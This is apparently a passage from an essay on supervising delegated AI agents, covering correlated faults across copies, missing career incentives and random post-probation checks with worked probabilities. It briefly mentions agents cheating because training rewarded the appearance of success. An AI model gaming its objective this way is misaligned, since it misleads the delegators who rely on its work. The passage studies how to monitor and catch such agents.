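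A more serious problem with the comparison is that AI agents can be copied. A hospital that lets a doctor work unsupervised is deciding about one person, but a delegator that does the same for an AI agent may be deciding about every copy. Suppose 5 percent of the candidates who pass a selection process are unsuitable. An employer that independently hires 20 people has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one unsuitable person, but practically no chance that all 20 are unsuitable. If a delegator runs 20 copies of one agent, there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are unsuitable and a 95 percent chance that none are.

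Both cases average one unsuitable worker, but the risks are very different. A company can usually cope with one bad employee in 20, and the other 19 may notice the mistakes. If 20 copies share a fault, none of them will notice it, and the delegator may have 20 bad contracts within hours. The delegator should therefore set one exposure limit for all the copies together. But once a fault is found in one copy, the delegator knows where to look in the rest, and the operator may be able to fix them all at once.

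### Agents without careers

An employee who cheats may lose wages, references and perhaps a professional licence. Much of the discipline in human organisations depends on the threat of these losses, which probably doesn't deter an AI model. The model has no rent to pay, and shutting down one copy leaves the others running. Its misbehaviour may also come from a flaw in training, such as an objective that rewarded the appearance of success, and threatening to dismiss the agent wouldn't correct that.

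The operator does have something to lose, so the incentives in probation can still work on it. The Italian bank's experience suggests a danger that the operator will switch the agent to a cheaper model after probation to save money. The work would get worse for a different reason than the bank employees' attendance did, but the delegator would be making the same mistake if it stopped checking.

The delegator can keep checking a random sample of an agent's jobs after probation ends. Suppose an agent fails on 5 percent of jobs during probation and 15 percent afterwards. If the delegator checks 20 of the next 200 jobs and investigates when it finds three or more failures, it has a 60 percent chance of catching the change. It would also investigate 8 percent of agents that hadn't changed. More checks raise the chance of catching the change. Unlike an employer, the delegator can also rerun all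 its original probe tasks overnight.
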